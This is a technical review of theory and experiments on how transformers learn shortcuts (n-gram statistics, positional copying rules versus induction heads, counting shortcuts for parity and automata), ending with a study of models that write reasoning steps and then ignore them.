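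On unigram and bigram text, the loss fell to a low point between steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,000. The low point came earlier for unigram text. The rise suggests that the models had begun to rely on longer patterns, which these texts lack. Different random starts hardly changed the curves.

The test shows that low-order statistics are enough for a model early in training, but not that the model depends on them. Belrose and colleagues tested dependence directly in image experiments, editing pictures of one class to have the average colours and pairwise pixel statistics of another. Partway through training, one type of network assigned over 40% of the edited pictures to the new class, compared with 10% expected by chance.

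Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, studied interactions beyond neighbouring tokens. They made "clones" of WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, that preserve interactions among only a limited number of tokens. To make each clone, they trained a special transformer whose depth sets this limit, then sampled text from it. With n layers, it captures interactions among at most 2^(n−1) + 1 tokens, so one, two and three layers give limits of two, three and five.

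They trained a small BERT-like model on the real articles and tested it on the clones. Its losses on all the clones were close together for about the first 20 passes through the data. The loss levelled off after about 60 passes on the low-order clones but kept falling on the high-order ones. Experiments with GPT-style models and a collection of simple children's stories also supported the sequential pattern. But so many passes over a small corpus are quite unlike pretraining, where a model sees most text about once.

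This order also appears in architectures other than transformers. Michaelov and colleagues compared 1,418 saved models with n-gram statistics of their training text. The models included Mamba and RWKV, which do not use standard attention. In every architecture, the model's probabilities matched unigram frequencies most closely at first, then bigram frequencies, and so on up to five-word sequences.

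Word frequency, n-gram probability and similarity in meaning to the context together explained up to 98% of the variance in the models' log-probabilities. Any good predictor of text would agree with these measures to a large extent, because it would also give common word sequences higher probability, so the result does not show that 98% of the models' behaviour is a shortcut.

In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) froze the weights of trained models and searched for a small subset that would predict like a bigram model when all other weights, except the token embeddings and some scaling weights, were set to zero. About 10 million weights were enough, regardless of model size. In Pythia 1B, 0.17% of the weights outside the embeddings produced predictions that correlated at 0.959 with true bigram predictions, compared with 0.632 for the full model. The largest share of these weights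 was in the feed-forward part of the first layer.

The search can find such subsets even in untrained networks, especially with trained embeddings inserted, so it may be building the mechanism rather than discovering it. But the correlations were lower in untrained networks. Removing the subset from a trained model also badly damaged its predictions, so the model evidently uses these weights.

The order may reflect frequency rather than simplicity. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that training may favour frequent patterns, and that frequent patterns in nature, or in the data people collect, happen to be simple. N-grams cannot settle this, because every occurrence of a three-token sequence contains its first two tokens, so the shorter sequence is always at least as common. Separating the explanations would require artificial text in which a complex pattern is more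 frequent than a simple one.

N-grams are also very different from the shortcuts in natural language inference. The shared-words rule compares two whole sentences, and the negation rule links a word to a label that may be far away. Nobody has shown when in pretraining a model can first use either cue, or whether it can do so before it can use the core feature.

### Why word pairs are easier for a transformer

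A bigram prediction depends only on the current token, so the model doesn't need earlier ones. Attention layers still held 17.9% of the bigram subnetwork's weights in the fully trained Pythia 1B, mostly in the matrices that determine what information a head passes on rather than which tokens it attends to. Three recent theoretical results bear on why models learn bigrams before features that require earlier tokens or a more complex rule.

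Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, calculated what the first steps of training do to each part of a transformer. After s steps of size η, the weights are approximately

output weights ≈ sη · B

value weights ≈ ½s(s − 1)η² · ΦᵀBᵀ

attention weights ≈ k(s)η⁴ · Q,

where k(s) = 3·C(s, 4) + 2·C(s, 3), and C(s, r) is the number of ways to choose r items from s. The matrix B records which token tends to follow which, and Φ records which tokens tend to occur earlier in the same context, such as "pond" before "fish". Q combines them into a measure of how useful one token is for predicting what follows another. The attention weights here determine which tokens exchange information, and the value weights determine what they pass on.

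With η = 0.005, the multipliers after five steps are 0.025 for the output, 0.00025 for the values and about 0.00000002 for attention. The matrices differ in size, so these numbers can't be compared directly, but their order is clear. For premise 2, we can also define an easier feature as one that enters the weights at a lower power of η, a measure that doesn't depend on observing which features the network relies on.

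The model has attention layers but no feed-forward layers, a separate dimension for every token in the vocabulary, and very small initial weights. Training uses the whole dataset at every step. The theorem covers only about five steps at this step size for the three-layer model and 200-token texts in the paper's experiment.

The approximation lasted much longer in practice. Im and colleagues trained that model on children's stories with a vocabulary of 3,000 words. At ten times the step size, the cosine similarity between actual and predicted weights was still above 0.7 after 100 passes, when the loss had fallen from 8.00 to 5.35. In Pythia-1.4B, an ordinary model with feed-forward layers, the patterns of association between tokens agreed closely with the theory early on and then drifted away from it. The theory is not evidence for or against premise 4, because predictions are still nearly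 uniform at this stage, so one feature hardly reduces another's gradient and the leading terms add up.

In Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026), in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs*, the reason for the delay is easier to see. Their network has to decide whether a particular symbol occurs in a string of any length. It takes a weighted average over the string, in which symbol i has a total attention weight γᵢ and an output weight βᵢ. Raising the attention score of symbol i changes the output by

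γᵢ · (βᵢ − Σⱼ βⱼγⱼ).

If all the output weights are equal, this is zero for every symbol, so attention receives no useful gradient until the output layer begins to distinguish the symbols.

Training attention for one step and then training the output layer provably fails for at least one target symbol, even if the output layer reaches its optimum. Training the output layer for one step, attention for one step, and then the output layer again succeeds for every target symbol. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, the first method reached 76% accuracy and the second reached 100%. When both parts trained together, the output weights still changed first.

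The early solution spreads attention evenly, so the network responds to the target symbol's share of the string, and one occurrence in a long string has little effect. Training only the output layer gave 86% accuracy. But this crude solution also gives attention its first useful gradient. An early cue can therefore help a network learn the core feature, which premise 4 does not allow for.

The proof uses a single attention head, a squared-error loss and weights that start at zero, and trains the parts in turn. The order mattered less when a model with four heads was trained on a task that required two symbols: training attention alone reached 94%, about the same as the three-step method. Some heads may have started with useful output weights by chance, and a large model has many heads. However, Rende and colleagues found a similar dependence between layers. If all the weights in their two-layer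 model start at zero, only the layer nearest the output receives a gradient, and that layer on its own can capture only links between pairs of tokens.

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Structure*, analysed training until the network had also learned the harder feature. Each input has an easy part, whose classes a straight boundary can separate, and a hard part, with one class in the middle and the other on both sides. They proved that the network learns these in two stages. In the first, it learns the easy part, while its predictions from the hard part alone remain no better than guessing. In the second, it learns the hard part and keeps the easy one.

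Both parts always agree with the label, so λ is zero. The network learns the second feature even though the first already fits the training examples, which is the opposite of what starvation would suggest. Part of the reason is probably that the loss penalizes large weights, which limits the margins.

This result assumes more than the other two. The transformer has one layer, replaces the usual attention formula with a ReLU, and uses labelled examples in its input to classify a new one. Separate blocks of weights handle the easy and hard parts, so the parts interact only through the loss. Training adds random noise to each step and sharply lowers the step size between stages. Gong and colleagues argue that the difference in difficulty causes the two stages, and that the change in step size only makes them easier to see.

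They also fine-tuned GPT-2 on CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. After five passes through the data, the model's answers were all grammatical but mostly wrong, and after 100 most were right. This fits the theory only loosely, because nobody has shown that grammar and facts in GPT-2 correspond to the theory's easy and hard parts.

### Does the early cue hold back the core feature?

Unlike most classifiers, a language model in pretraining sees most passages about once, which affects premise 4. The research that Biderman and colleagues review suggests that a model memorises text word for word only after considerable repetition. Exceptions to a shortcut should therefore keep producing gradients during pretraining, as they do in the XOR theorem, whereas a model can memorise them during fine-tuning.

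The optimiser could weaken the suppression. Language models are usually trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. If the gradients on a weight all shrink to 4% of their former size, the division restores the updates to their former size.

In a task without random variation and with λ = 0.01, updates to a weight used only for the core feature would stay at about 99% of their original size with batches of 1,000 examples. With single examples, they would fall to 20%, because rare large gradients from the counterexamples increase the divisor. Plain gradient descent would reduce the updates to 4% at either batch size.

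But most weights in a language model serve many features at once. Gradients from the other features, and from random variation in the text, set most of Adam's divisor, so much of the suppression remains. The proofs discussed here all use plain or noisy gradient descent, so Adam's effect on suppression is an open question. Adam does not seem to change the order of learning, since the image networks of Belrose and colleagues were trained with a variant of it and still learned low-order statistics first.

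A classifier has one label per example, whereas a language model learns to predict every token in a text. A shortcut may be enough to predict the next word of "The doctor was paid by the actor", but predicting a later sentence about who has the money depends on the core feature. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) describes two ways that later tokens can shape what a transformer computes at an earlier position. The transformer may compute information there for later use, or it may reuse computations it learned for other positions. The core feature can therefore receive gradient from tokens that the shortcut does not help to predict.

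Predicting one token at a time can also make suppression worse. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) gives the example of finding a path through a graph in which many branches leave the starting point. Only the first step requires working out which branch leads to the goal. In training, the model is always given the correct path so far, so it can get every later step right by following the branch it is already on. The later steps then contribute nothing to learning how to trace the path back from the goal. More data does not help, because this cue never fails on the later steps and δ is zero.

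The most direct test of whether a simpler solution delays a better one in a transformer comes from Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024), in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*. They trained small transformers on sequences in which each token depends only on the one before it. The probabilities differed between sequences, so the model had to estimate them from each sequence. The models first learned to predict from how often each token had appeared, then later switched rapidly to the correct rule, which is based on pairs of adjacent tokens. Edelman and colleagues found evidence that the simpler solution may have delayed the better one.

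No comparable experiment exists for a large language model. Pythia learned lower-order n-gram statistics before higher-order ones, but the higher-order ones might have taken just as long to learn on their own. To test whether a cue delays learning of the core feature, researchers would have to remove the cue from the pretraining text, or make it uninformative, and check whether the model then learns the feature sooner.

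### What later training changes

Premise 5, that the first useful cue blocks the learning of everything after it, fails as a general rule. Language models learn higher-order structure after they have learned frequencies and word pairs. In the comparison by Michaelov and colleagues, agreement with each low-order statistic rose and then fell, and it fell further in larger models.

The early cue does not disappear, though. Chang and Bergen found that the bigram subnetwork in Pythia 1B matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than two thousand steps after the full model had come closest to them. The subnetwork was still present at the end of training, at step 143,000, although it was less compact. With half a million weights, its correlation with bigram predictions was 0.949 at its peak and 0.919 at the end. The full model had stopped behaving like a bigram model but still depended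 on this subnetwork. Small networks that learned the core feature similarly kept the shortcut.

Larger Pythia models later got better again at predicting the bigram gibberish. In the 12-billion-parameter model, loss on this text began to fall over the course of a passage only after step 8,000, which suggests that the model was picking up the unusual statistics from the passage itself. Belrose and colleagues regard the link between this learning within a passage and the renewed improvement as correlational. If the first does explain the second, the models learned a more flexible rule that also covers text of this kind, rather than returning to their early one.

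All these measurements are averages over many tokens, so a particular shortcut could persist while the average improves. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that smooth loss curves can hide sudden gains in individual skills. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which the mix of training sentences determined whether models learned a hierarchical rule of grammar or a surface shortcut. Models can therefore recover from a shortcut, but whether they do depends on the data.

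Without premise 5, the shallow-network results predict a delay of unknown length rather than a permanent shortcut. To explain why a finished model still uses a cue, one would have to show that training ended before the delay was over, that counterexamples were too rare, or that the model learned the core feature but gave it too little weight.

| Premise | Verdict for language models | Main limit |
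|---|---|---|
| 1. The text contains a cue that usually gives the right continuation | Supported | Nobody has measured λ or δ for particular cues at web scale |
| 2. The cue is easier to use than the core feature | Supported for word pairs | Untested for cues such as negation or shared words |
| 3. The network learns the cue first | Supported for n-grams, in models of up to 12 billion parameters | Frequency could explain the order as well as simplicity does |
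| 4. The cue then suppresses the core feature | Untested in large models | Small transformers show some delay, but an early solution can also help later learning |
| 5. Nothing later reverses this | Contradicted as a general rule | Individual shortcuts may still persist, especially where counterexamples are absent |

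## Position or content: how training data selects an attention mechanism

The transformer proofs discussed so far mainly describe the order in which a model learns things, not whether it ends up with a shortcut. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) proves that whether one small transformer learns a shortcut depends on how varied its training sequences are.

### The copying task

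In one task, a special *trigger* token appears twice in a sequence of otherwise random tokens, and the model has to predict the token after the second trigger. The correct answer is the token that followed the first trigger. *Birth of a Transformer* introduced a task of this kind in 2023.

Every training sequence consists of ℓ random tokens, the trigger, the answer, another ℓ random tokens and the trigger again. The second trigger is therefore at position T = 2ℓ + 3, and the first copy of the answer is at ℓ + 2 = (T + 1)/2, exactly in the middle.

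Two rules always give the right answer on such data. One copies the middle token, whatever the tokens are. The other is an *induction head*, an attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. The two rules copy from different positions when the gaps differ in length. With one random token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9, but the answer is at position 3. An induction head copies the answer, while the midpoint rule copies the random token at position 5.

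The midpoint rule is the shortcut here. No training example contradicts it, so the counterexample fraction λ is zero.

### How one update stores both mechanisms

The model has a single attention layer. Each token's vector records its position, its identity and the identity of the token before it. All weights start at zero, and training consists of one large step on the value weights and then one on the attention weights.

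Before training, attention is uniform, so each token gets a share of 1/T. The answer always occurs somewhere in the sequence, so the first step makes the model more likely to output any token it attends to. Attending to the right place now improves the prediction, which gives the attention weights a useful gradient. (For the same reason, attention learned after the output layer in the network that Han and Ghoshdastidar studied.)

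In training, the first copy of the answer is both in the middle of the sequence and right after a trigger. The second step links the final trigger to both properties. Let q_ℓ be the share of training sequences with gap ℓ, let T(ℓ) = 2ℓ + 3, and let n be the number of different trigger tokens. Up to a common factor, the main terms in the attention scores are

positional link for gap ℓ: q_ℓ/T(ℓ)

content link for each trigger: (1/n) · Σ_ℓ q_ℓ/T(ℓ).

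Each link strengthens with the number of training sequences that use it. The midpoint rule needs a separate link for every sequence length, such as from position 9 to position 5 and from position 11 to position 6. Varied gaps therefore weaken the positional term by dividing the training sequences among many links. An induction head needs only one link per trigger, whatever the gap, so varied gaps do not weaken the content term. More trigger types do weaken it, because each sequence contains only one of them. The factor 1/T(ℓ) comes from the uniform attention at the start of training, which gives each token in a long sequence less influence on the output.

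Suppose there are two trigger types. If every gap is 3, the positional link has strength 1/9, or 0.111, and each content link has half that, 0.056. On a sequence with unequal gaps, the model copies from the middle. If the gaps are spread evenly from 3 to 8, the link from position 9 to position 5 has strength 1/6 × 1/9, or 0.019, while each content link has 0.038. The step is large enough that the softmax puts nearly all of the attention on the stronger link.

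This arithmetic leaves out some smaller terms, but the attention matrices that Kawata and colleagues plotted for these two settings show the same reversal.

### The max-sum ratio

Kawata and colleagues measure the diversity of the gaps with the *max-sum ratio*,

R = max_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ) ÷ Σ_ℓ (q_ℓ/ℓ).

This compares the strongest positional link with the content term before it is divided among the triggers. (It uses ℓ in place of T(ℓ), which changes the result by at most a constant factor.) If every gap is 3, R is 1. For gaps spread evenly from 3 to 8, the common factor q_ℓ = 1/6 cancels and

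R = (1/3) ÷ (1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8) = 0.333 ÷ 1.218 ≈ 0.27.

One can read 1/R as an effective number of gap lengths. Six lengths occur here, but 1/R is about 3.7 because the short ones have more weight.

The theorem has two thresholds, both of order 1/n. If R is below the lower one, the trained model copies correctly for any two gaps that fit into the maximum length. If R is above the upper one, the model fails on some sequences with unequal gaps. So the effective number of gap lengths has to grow in proportion to the number of triggers. The theorem does not give the constants, so it does not determine whether 0.27 is low enough in a particular case.

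The theorem holds even with unlimited training data, so more sequences of the same kind would not remove the shortcut. The amount of data did matter in an earlier analysis, *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model* (Cui, Behrens and colleagues, 2024), where an attention layer had to imitate another whose attention depended partly on position and partly on content. As the number of training examples grew relative to the size of the token vectors, the solution with the lowest loss switched from positional to content-based. This is probably because a positional rule could not fully reproduce the target, so more data counted against it, whereas no amount of equal-gap data counts against a positional rule in the copying task.

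Kawata and colleagues also proved a version of their result for finite training sets. The number of examples it requires grows with the fifth power of the vocabulary size, which seems higher than necessary, since their one-layer experiments needed only 8,192 examples.

### Why longer gaps help more than a wider range

If the gaps are equally common, widening their range always lowers R, but very slowly when the range starts with short gaps. The table shows how wide the range must be for R to fall to 0.1.

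| Shortest gap | Longest gap needed | Number of different gaps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,367 | 12,367 |
| 3 | 71 | 69 |
| 10 | 26 | 17 |

The shortest gap has the strongest positional link. When the range starts at 1, that link has strength 1 and the others add 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, so the total grows only logarithmically with the number of gaps. Reducing the ratio of the strongest link to the total to 1/n therefore takes a number of gaps exponential in n. If the shortest gap is about n, the links have similar strengths, so a number of gaps proportional to n is enough.

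The compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length, so Kawata and colleagues calculated which mix of gaps needs the least compute while keeping the ratio at or below 1/n. This mix uses gaps from 1 to n, each with a probability proportional to its length. For ten triggers, a gap of 10 is ten times as common as a gap of 1, and all ten positional links are equally strong. The average squared gap is 55, compared with 348 for gaps spread evenly from 10 to 26. The calculation minimises compute per sequence but does not account for how many sequences training needs, so the best mix in practice could be different.

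### What the trained models did

Kawata and colleagues first tested the one-layer model from the theory, using ranges of gaps between 3 and 15. The test sequences matched training sequences in total length, but the first trigger was in a different place. Accuracy tended to rise as the longest gap increased. With more trigger types, the models needed a wider range of gaps to succeed, as the theorem predicts.

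The theory also predicts two kinds of error. The model may copy the token in the middle, or it may copy from the answer's position in the shortest training sequences, regardless of where the second trigger is. The second error happens because the update also links trigger tokens directly to positions, and the link from the shortest gap is usually the strongest. Midpoint errors were most common when the range of gaps was narrow, and both kinds declined as the longest gap increased.

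These errors are better evidence for the mechanism than accuracy alone, because a model that had failed to learn the task would not be expected to copy from those two positions in particular. The error rates are slightly too high, though, because they include cases where the wrong position happened to contain the right token.

A second experiment removed several simplifications. Kawata and colleagues used a three-layer transformer with feed-forward layers and separate query and key weights, trained all its weights together with AdamW, and no longer gave it the identity of the previous token. More varied gaps again raised accuracy on unequal gaps and reduced both kinds of error, but the transition was less sharp than in the one-layer model.

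This experiment used only one trigger type, so it did not test the effect of the number of triggers. Training also stopped as soon as the model got more than 90% of new equal-gap sequences right. The result therefore shows which mechanism a model relies on when it first solves the task, but a model that relied on the midpoint might have developed an induction head with more training.

### Competition without suppression

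The positional and content mechanisms both appear in the same update, when the model's predictions are still almost uniform, and the training data determines their relative strength. So this theorem does not involve feature suppression, in which one learned cue slows the learning of another.

This shows that λ alone cannot predict whether a model takes a shortcut. λ is zero for gaps of exactly 3, for gaps from 3 to 8, and for any other equal-gap data, yet the model learns the shortcut from some of these datasets and an induction head from others. The datasets differ in how many separate links each rule needs.

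*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where suppression does occur. For example, "Turing" usually follows "Alan", but in a document about the mathematician Alan Baker, "Baker" follows it. A model can memorise the usual pair or use an induction head to copy the name that appears in the document. In the paper's two-layer transformer, memorising requires changing only one component of the weights. An induction head requires changing three, which find the previous token, match it to the current one and read out the answer. In the experiments, the model therefore memorised pairs first.

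Let f_r be the share of queries about rare tokens, which have no memorised partner, and f_v the share of the remaining queries where the usual partner is wrong. Once the model has memorised the pairs, the fraction of the induction head's original gradient that survives is approximately

f_r + (1 − f_r) · f_v.

If both shares are 10%, this is 19%. The formula assumes the model is completely confident in the memorised pairs. Training with cross-entropy would not make it that confident if the pairs are sometimes wrong, so the surviving fraction should be somewhat larger. Repetition also helps the induction head. If the relevant pair occurs b times in a long context, the head's gradient is about b times as large.

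Each theory uses training data that excludes the shortcut the other studies. Kawata and colleagues draw the answer at random for each sequence, so there are no pairs to memorise. Musat and colleagues shift the positions at random, so no fixed position predicts the answer. Real text can contain both memorisable pairs and predictive positions, and no theorem covers an induction head that competes with both at once.

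Other experiments show that the data can also determine which solution a model has later in training. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports a critical level of data diversity. Transformers trained below that level moved from a simple early solution to memorising their training data, while those trained above it switched abruptly to an induction head. The critical level differed between random starts.

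*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) used a task where choosing the token with the highest value was a shortcut, and varied how often the shortcut gave the right answer. When the shortcut was right on 90% of the training examples, one-layer models ended with almost 99% of their attention on that token, and none of the runs generalised. Some models in the study generalised and later lost that ability.

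### How much carries over to language models

The copying theorem's proof covers only two gradient steps. Han and Ghoshdastidar suggest that single steps of this kind may be a reasonable simplification of how transformers train, but their method continued to train the output layer afterwards. The theorem covers no such further training, so it leaves open whether later updates would strengthen the weaker mechanism.

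Giving the model the previous token's identity matters more. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) shows that a one-layer transformer without this help would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer one that can do the task. To form an induction head, an ordinary transformer first has to learn a head that passes on the previous token, but it can use the midpoint rule without one. The theorem therefore probably makes the induction head look easier to learn than it is. The three-layer experiment suggests that diversity still matters when the model has to learn the previous-token head itself, but there is no proof for that case.

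The model in the theorem has a separate vector for each absolute position. Many language models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. If every gap is 3, such a model could learn to look four places back. If the gaps vary, the distance varies too, and a single head that uses only distance could not even fit the training data. Varied gaps might discourage the shortcut more strongly under RoPE than in the theorem's model. Kawata and colleagues leave this case to future work.

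Experiments with relative positions show which positional rules carry over to longer inputs. In *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026), transformers learned to copy the token three places back in sequences of up to 16 tokens. At 48 tokens, the model with relative positions (RoPE) was still perfect, while accuracy with absolute positions had fallen to 37%. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) reports that rules fail even with RoPE when the distance they depend on grows with the sequence, as the distance to the midpoint does. On sequences three times as long as those in training, a one-layer model scored 0.87 at finding the previous token and 0.10 on a copying task whose distance grows with length.

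A fixed-distance rule can also fail when the length stays the same but the relevant token is at a new distance. *Distance generalization in transformers* (2026) reports that, for models trained on distances between 15 and 25, turning off RoPE, or a similar scheme called ALiBi, improved performance in most cases. Relative positions therefore change which shortcuts are available but do not remove them.

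Trained language models do develop induction heads that rely on content. *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (2026) examined four RoPE models with 135 million to 7 billion parameters and found that heads with stronger induction behaviour depended less on position (rank correlations from −0.55 to −0.74).

Language models also use position. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of people and the foods they love. They copied internal activity from one prompt into another, arranged so that each possible mechanism would produce a different answer. The models looked up the answer partly by its position in the list and partly by content, such as the word "pie". In a small Gemma model given 20 groups of three linked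 items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where content mattered more.

This resembles the mixture in the theorem, but an item's place in a list is not the same as its token position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues studied models that were already trained, so their results do not show whether varied training data produced the mixture.

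Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, did vary the training text. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens of web text and changed how many passages contained a repeated word pair. When only 30% did, no induction heads formed. In further experiments with artificial data, the formation of induction heads depended most on how often pairs recurred and how reliably the same second token followed the first. The copying task meets both conditions by design, because its pair recurs in every sequence and the answer never changes. Diverse distances can therefore favour an induction head over a positional rule only if pairs recur often enough in the text for induction heads to form.

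Aoyama and colleagues did not separately vary the distances between repeated pairs, and Kawata and colleagues tested only artificial sequences. The max-sum ratio would need a new definition before it could be applied to real text, where the two gaps usually differ. Distances in ordinary prose vary so much that a midpoint rule would rarely help. Positional shortcuts are more likely in text with a fixed layout, such as forms, tables and fine-tuning examples that follow one template. To test this, researchers could fine-tune a model on templates with fixed or varied spacing, while keeping the answers and the number of examples the same.

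More varied training data can sometimes encourage shortcuts, however. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues studied simplified transformers that have to decide whether two points in a graph, or network, are connected. A model with L layers can do this exactly if the shortest path between any two connected points has at most 3^L links, which is nine for two layers. They proved that whether the model learns this exact method depends on whether most of the training graphs are within that limit. Adding many graphs beyond that limit would make the data more varied, but it could push the model towards a heuristic.

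## Skipped steps: shortcuts in multi-step computation

The two-layer transformers in the study by Ye and colleagues can follow a path of nine links, so they do not need one layer per link. Researchers also call this a shortcut, here meaning a computation that reaches the answer in fewer sequential steps than the process it imitates. Such a *computational shortcut* need not rely on a spurious cue. It can be correct on every input up to a given length, in which case neither training nor testing within that length will produce a counterexample.

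### Parity in eight steps, three or one

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string has an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. The string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0 has five ones, so its parity is 1. There are at least three ways to work this out.

The first goes through the string step by step, starting at 0 and flipping the result at every 1. The running result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, and the last value is the answer.

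The second method combines neighbouring bits in pairs, writing 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Each level halves the list, so eight bits take three levels.

| Level | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 11, 01, 10 | 1, 0, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 10, 11 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 |

The third counts the ones all at once and looks up whether 5 is odd. A single transformer layer can do this. Attention spread evenly over the string gives the share of ones, 5/8, and the feed-forward network converts that share into the parity.

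All three methods give the same answer for each of the 256 eight-bit strings, but they require a network to learn different things. The first two need only a rule for two bits, which has four cases. Counting needs a separate answer for each count from 0 to 8, and learning the answer for 5 does not give the network the answer for 6.

Suppose that no training string had more than five ones, and the test string is 1 1 1 0 1 1 1 0. The step-by-step method ends at 0, which is correct. The pairwise method gives 0, 1, 0, 1, then 1, 1, then 0. The counting method gets a count of 6 but has no learned answer for it, because no training example had that count.

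The pairwise method has a different weakness in an ordinary transformer, where each level uses a different layer with its own weights. A 16-bit string needs a fourth level, which training on 8-bit strings would not have taught.

### How few layers are enough

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, generalised this example to all finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states, whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input:

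qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ).

Here qₜ is the state after t inputs, σₜ is the t-th input, and δ is the transition rule. Parity has two states, and an input of 1 switches between them. A transformer could imitate T steps with T layers. Liu and colleagues call a solution a shortcut if its number of layers grows more slowly than T. They also require moderate width, because a wide enough network could store every answer.

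They proved that every finite automaton has a shortcut with about log T layers. The construction treats each input as a function from states to states and combines neighbouring functions in pairs, as in the table above. For 100 inputs, this takes seven levels.

For *solvable* automata, the number of layers does not depend on T. An algebraic theorem shows that any such automaton can be split into counters that wrap around, like parity, and memory cells that an input can reset. One layer can simulate each part. But the required width can grow with T, and it grows extremely fast with the number of states.

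Tracking every possible reordering of five objects is not solvable in this sense. Liu and colleagues proved that no transformer of fixed depth and moderate width and precision can track them all for arbitrarily long inputs, unless two classes of parallel computation, TC⁰ and NC¹, are equal. Most researchers expect them to differ, but *Applicative theories can count* (2026) still lists the question as open.

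### What training finds, and where it fails

These theorems show that shortcuts exist, but not whether gradient descent finds them. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs and giving the correct state after every input. For each automaton, including the one in the five-object task, the best of 20 runs predicted over 99% of states correctly on new sequences from the same source. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell after rising.

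The parity models failed as expected if they were using the counting method. Each bit in training was a fair coin flip, so strings with far more ones than zeros, or far fewer, were rare. For example, among a million strings of 100 fair flips, about 40 have 70 or more ones, and there is less than one chance in a thousand that any has 80 or more. Accuracy dropped as the proportion of ones in the test strings moved away from one half, and the errors were concentrated on unusual counts.

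Accuracy also fell on strings longer than those in training. Randomly shifting the position labels during training helped but did not solve the problem, so unfamiliar positions explain only part of the drop. A recurrent network, which applies the same update at every input, remained perfectly accurate on both tests.

Both senses of "shortcut" apply here. Counting is a valid way to compute parity, but a network whose learned table covers only some counts follows a rule that works on the training distribution and fails outside it. This failure doesn't require a misleading cue. No training example contradicts the incomplete table, so λ is zero. The network depends on the count, an intermediate quantity that the original process never uses.

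Liu and colleagues inferred the counting method mainly from their models' errors and did not fully reverse-engineer the models. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) traced the computation through the layers for reorderings of objects and found two mechanisms. One resembles the pairwise method. The other first works out whether the total number of swaps is even or odd, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then finds the correct order among those left in a similar pairwise way.

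They found no evidence of step-by-step simulation, even when the model had enough layers for it. The mechanism a model learned varied between random starts, and this sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Training first on another task could steer a model towards either mechanism.

### Do written steps prevent skipping?

A model that writes down intermediate results runs all its layers again for each new token, so the number of sequential steps can grow with the problem. This removes the limit that makes computational shortcuts necessary. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write out each state, with attention that favoured recent tokens, the models remained perfectly accurate on strings with unusual counts and on longer strings.

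Written steps can also greatly reduce the training data a model needs. Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, trained six-layer transformers to add up to 20 numbers modulo 5, keeping only the remainder after division by 5. The models learned the task from about 1,700 examples when running totals were written after the input, but never learned it when only the final answer followed.

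But the models did not seem to learn one addition step and reuse it. Ebrahimi and colleagues added up the examples needed to learn each length separately and divided the total by the number needed to learn all lengths together. A reusable step should make this ratio much larger than 1, since training on one length would help with the others. For transformers with written steps, the ratio was 0.28 for lengths from 2 to 10, which means that learning the lengths together took over three times as many examples as learning them separately.

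A model may also write a step and then ignore it. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, studied how this develops in three-layer transformers trained on two million short calculations modulo 97. An example is

2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96,

where the model sees the first expression and has to produce the middle step and the answer. The researchers randomly replaced a number in the multiplication in a share ε₁ of the examples, and the first number of the middle step in a share ε₂. The answer always remained that of the original problem. The prompt therefore led to the right answer in about 1 − ε₁ of the examples, and the written step in about 1 − ε₂.

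Without noise in the written step, the models could get the right answer from either that step or the prompt, and they relied on the step. Wang and colleagues attribute this to simplicity bias, because getting the answer from the step takes one operation and getting it from the prompt takes two. When the prompt required another operation, it took more noise in the written step before the models began to skip it.

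With 1% noise in the prompt and 10% in the step, the model changed its method during training. It first used the written step and got about 90% of answers right. Then, for a time, its predictions were close to uniform whenever the prompt and the step disagreed. Finally, it calculated the answer from the prompt alone and got about 99% right.

In this experiment the written step is the easy cue, with a λ of about 0.1, and the harder, more accurate rule skips that step. The change from the easy cue to the harder rule resembles the late recovery of XOR in small networks. It also shows the limit of written reasoning as a cure for shortcuts. Next-token training teaches a model to produce the steps, but to use them only as far as they help predict the answer. If the steps in the training text are less reliable than the prompt, ignoring them lowers the loss.

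To measure skipping, Wang and colleagues replaced the number in the written step with a random one and calculated the share of the model's answers that stayed the same. A share near 0 means the model uses the step, and a share near 1 means the model skips it.

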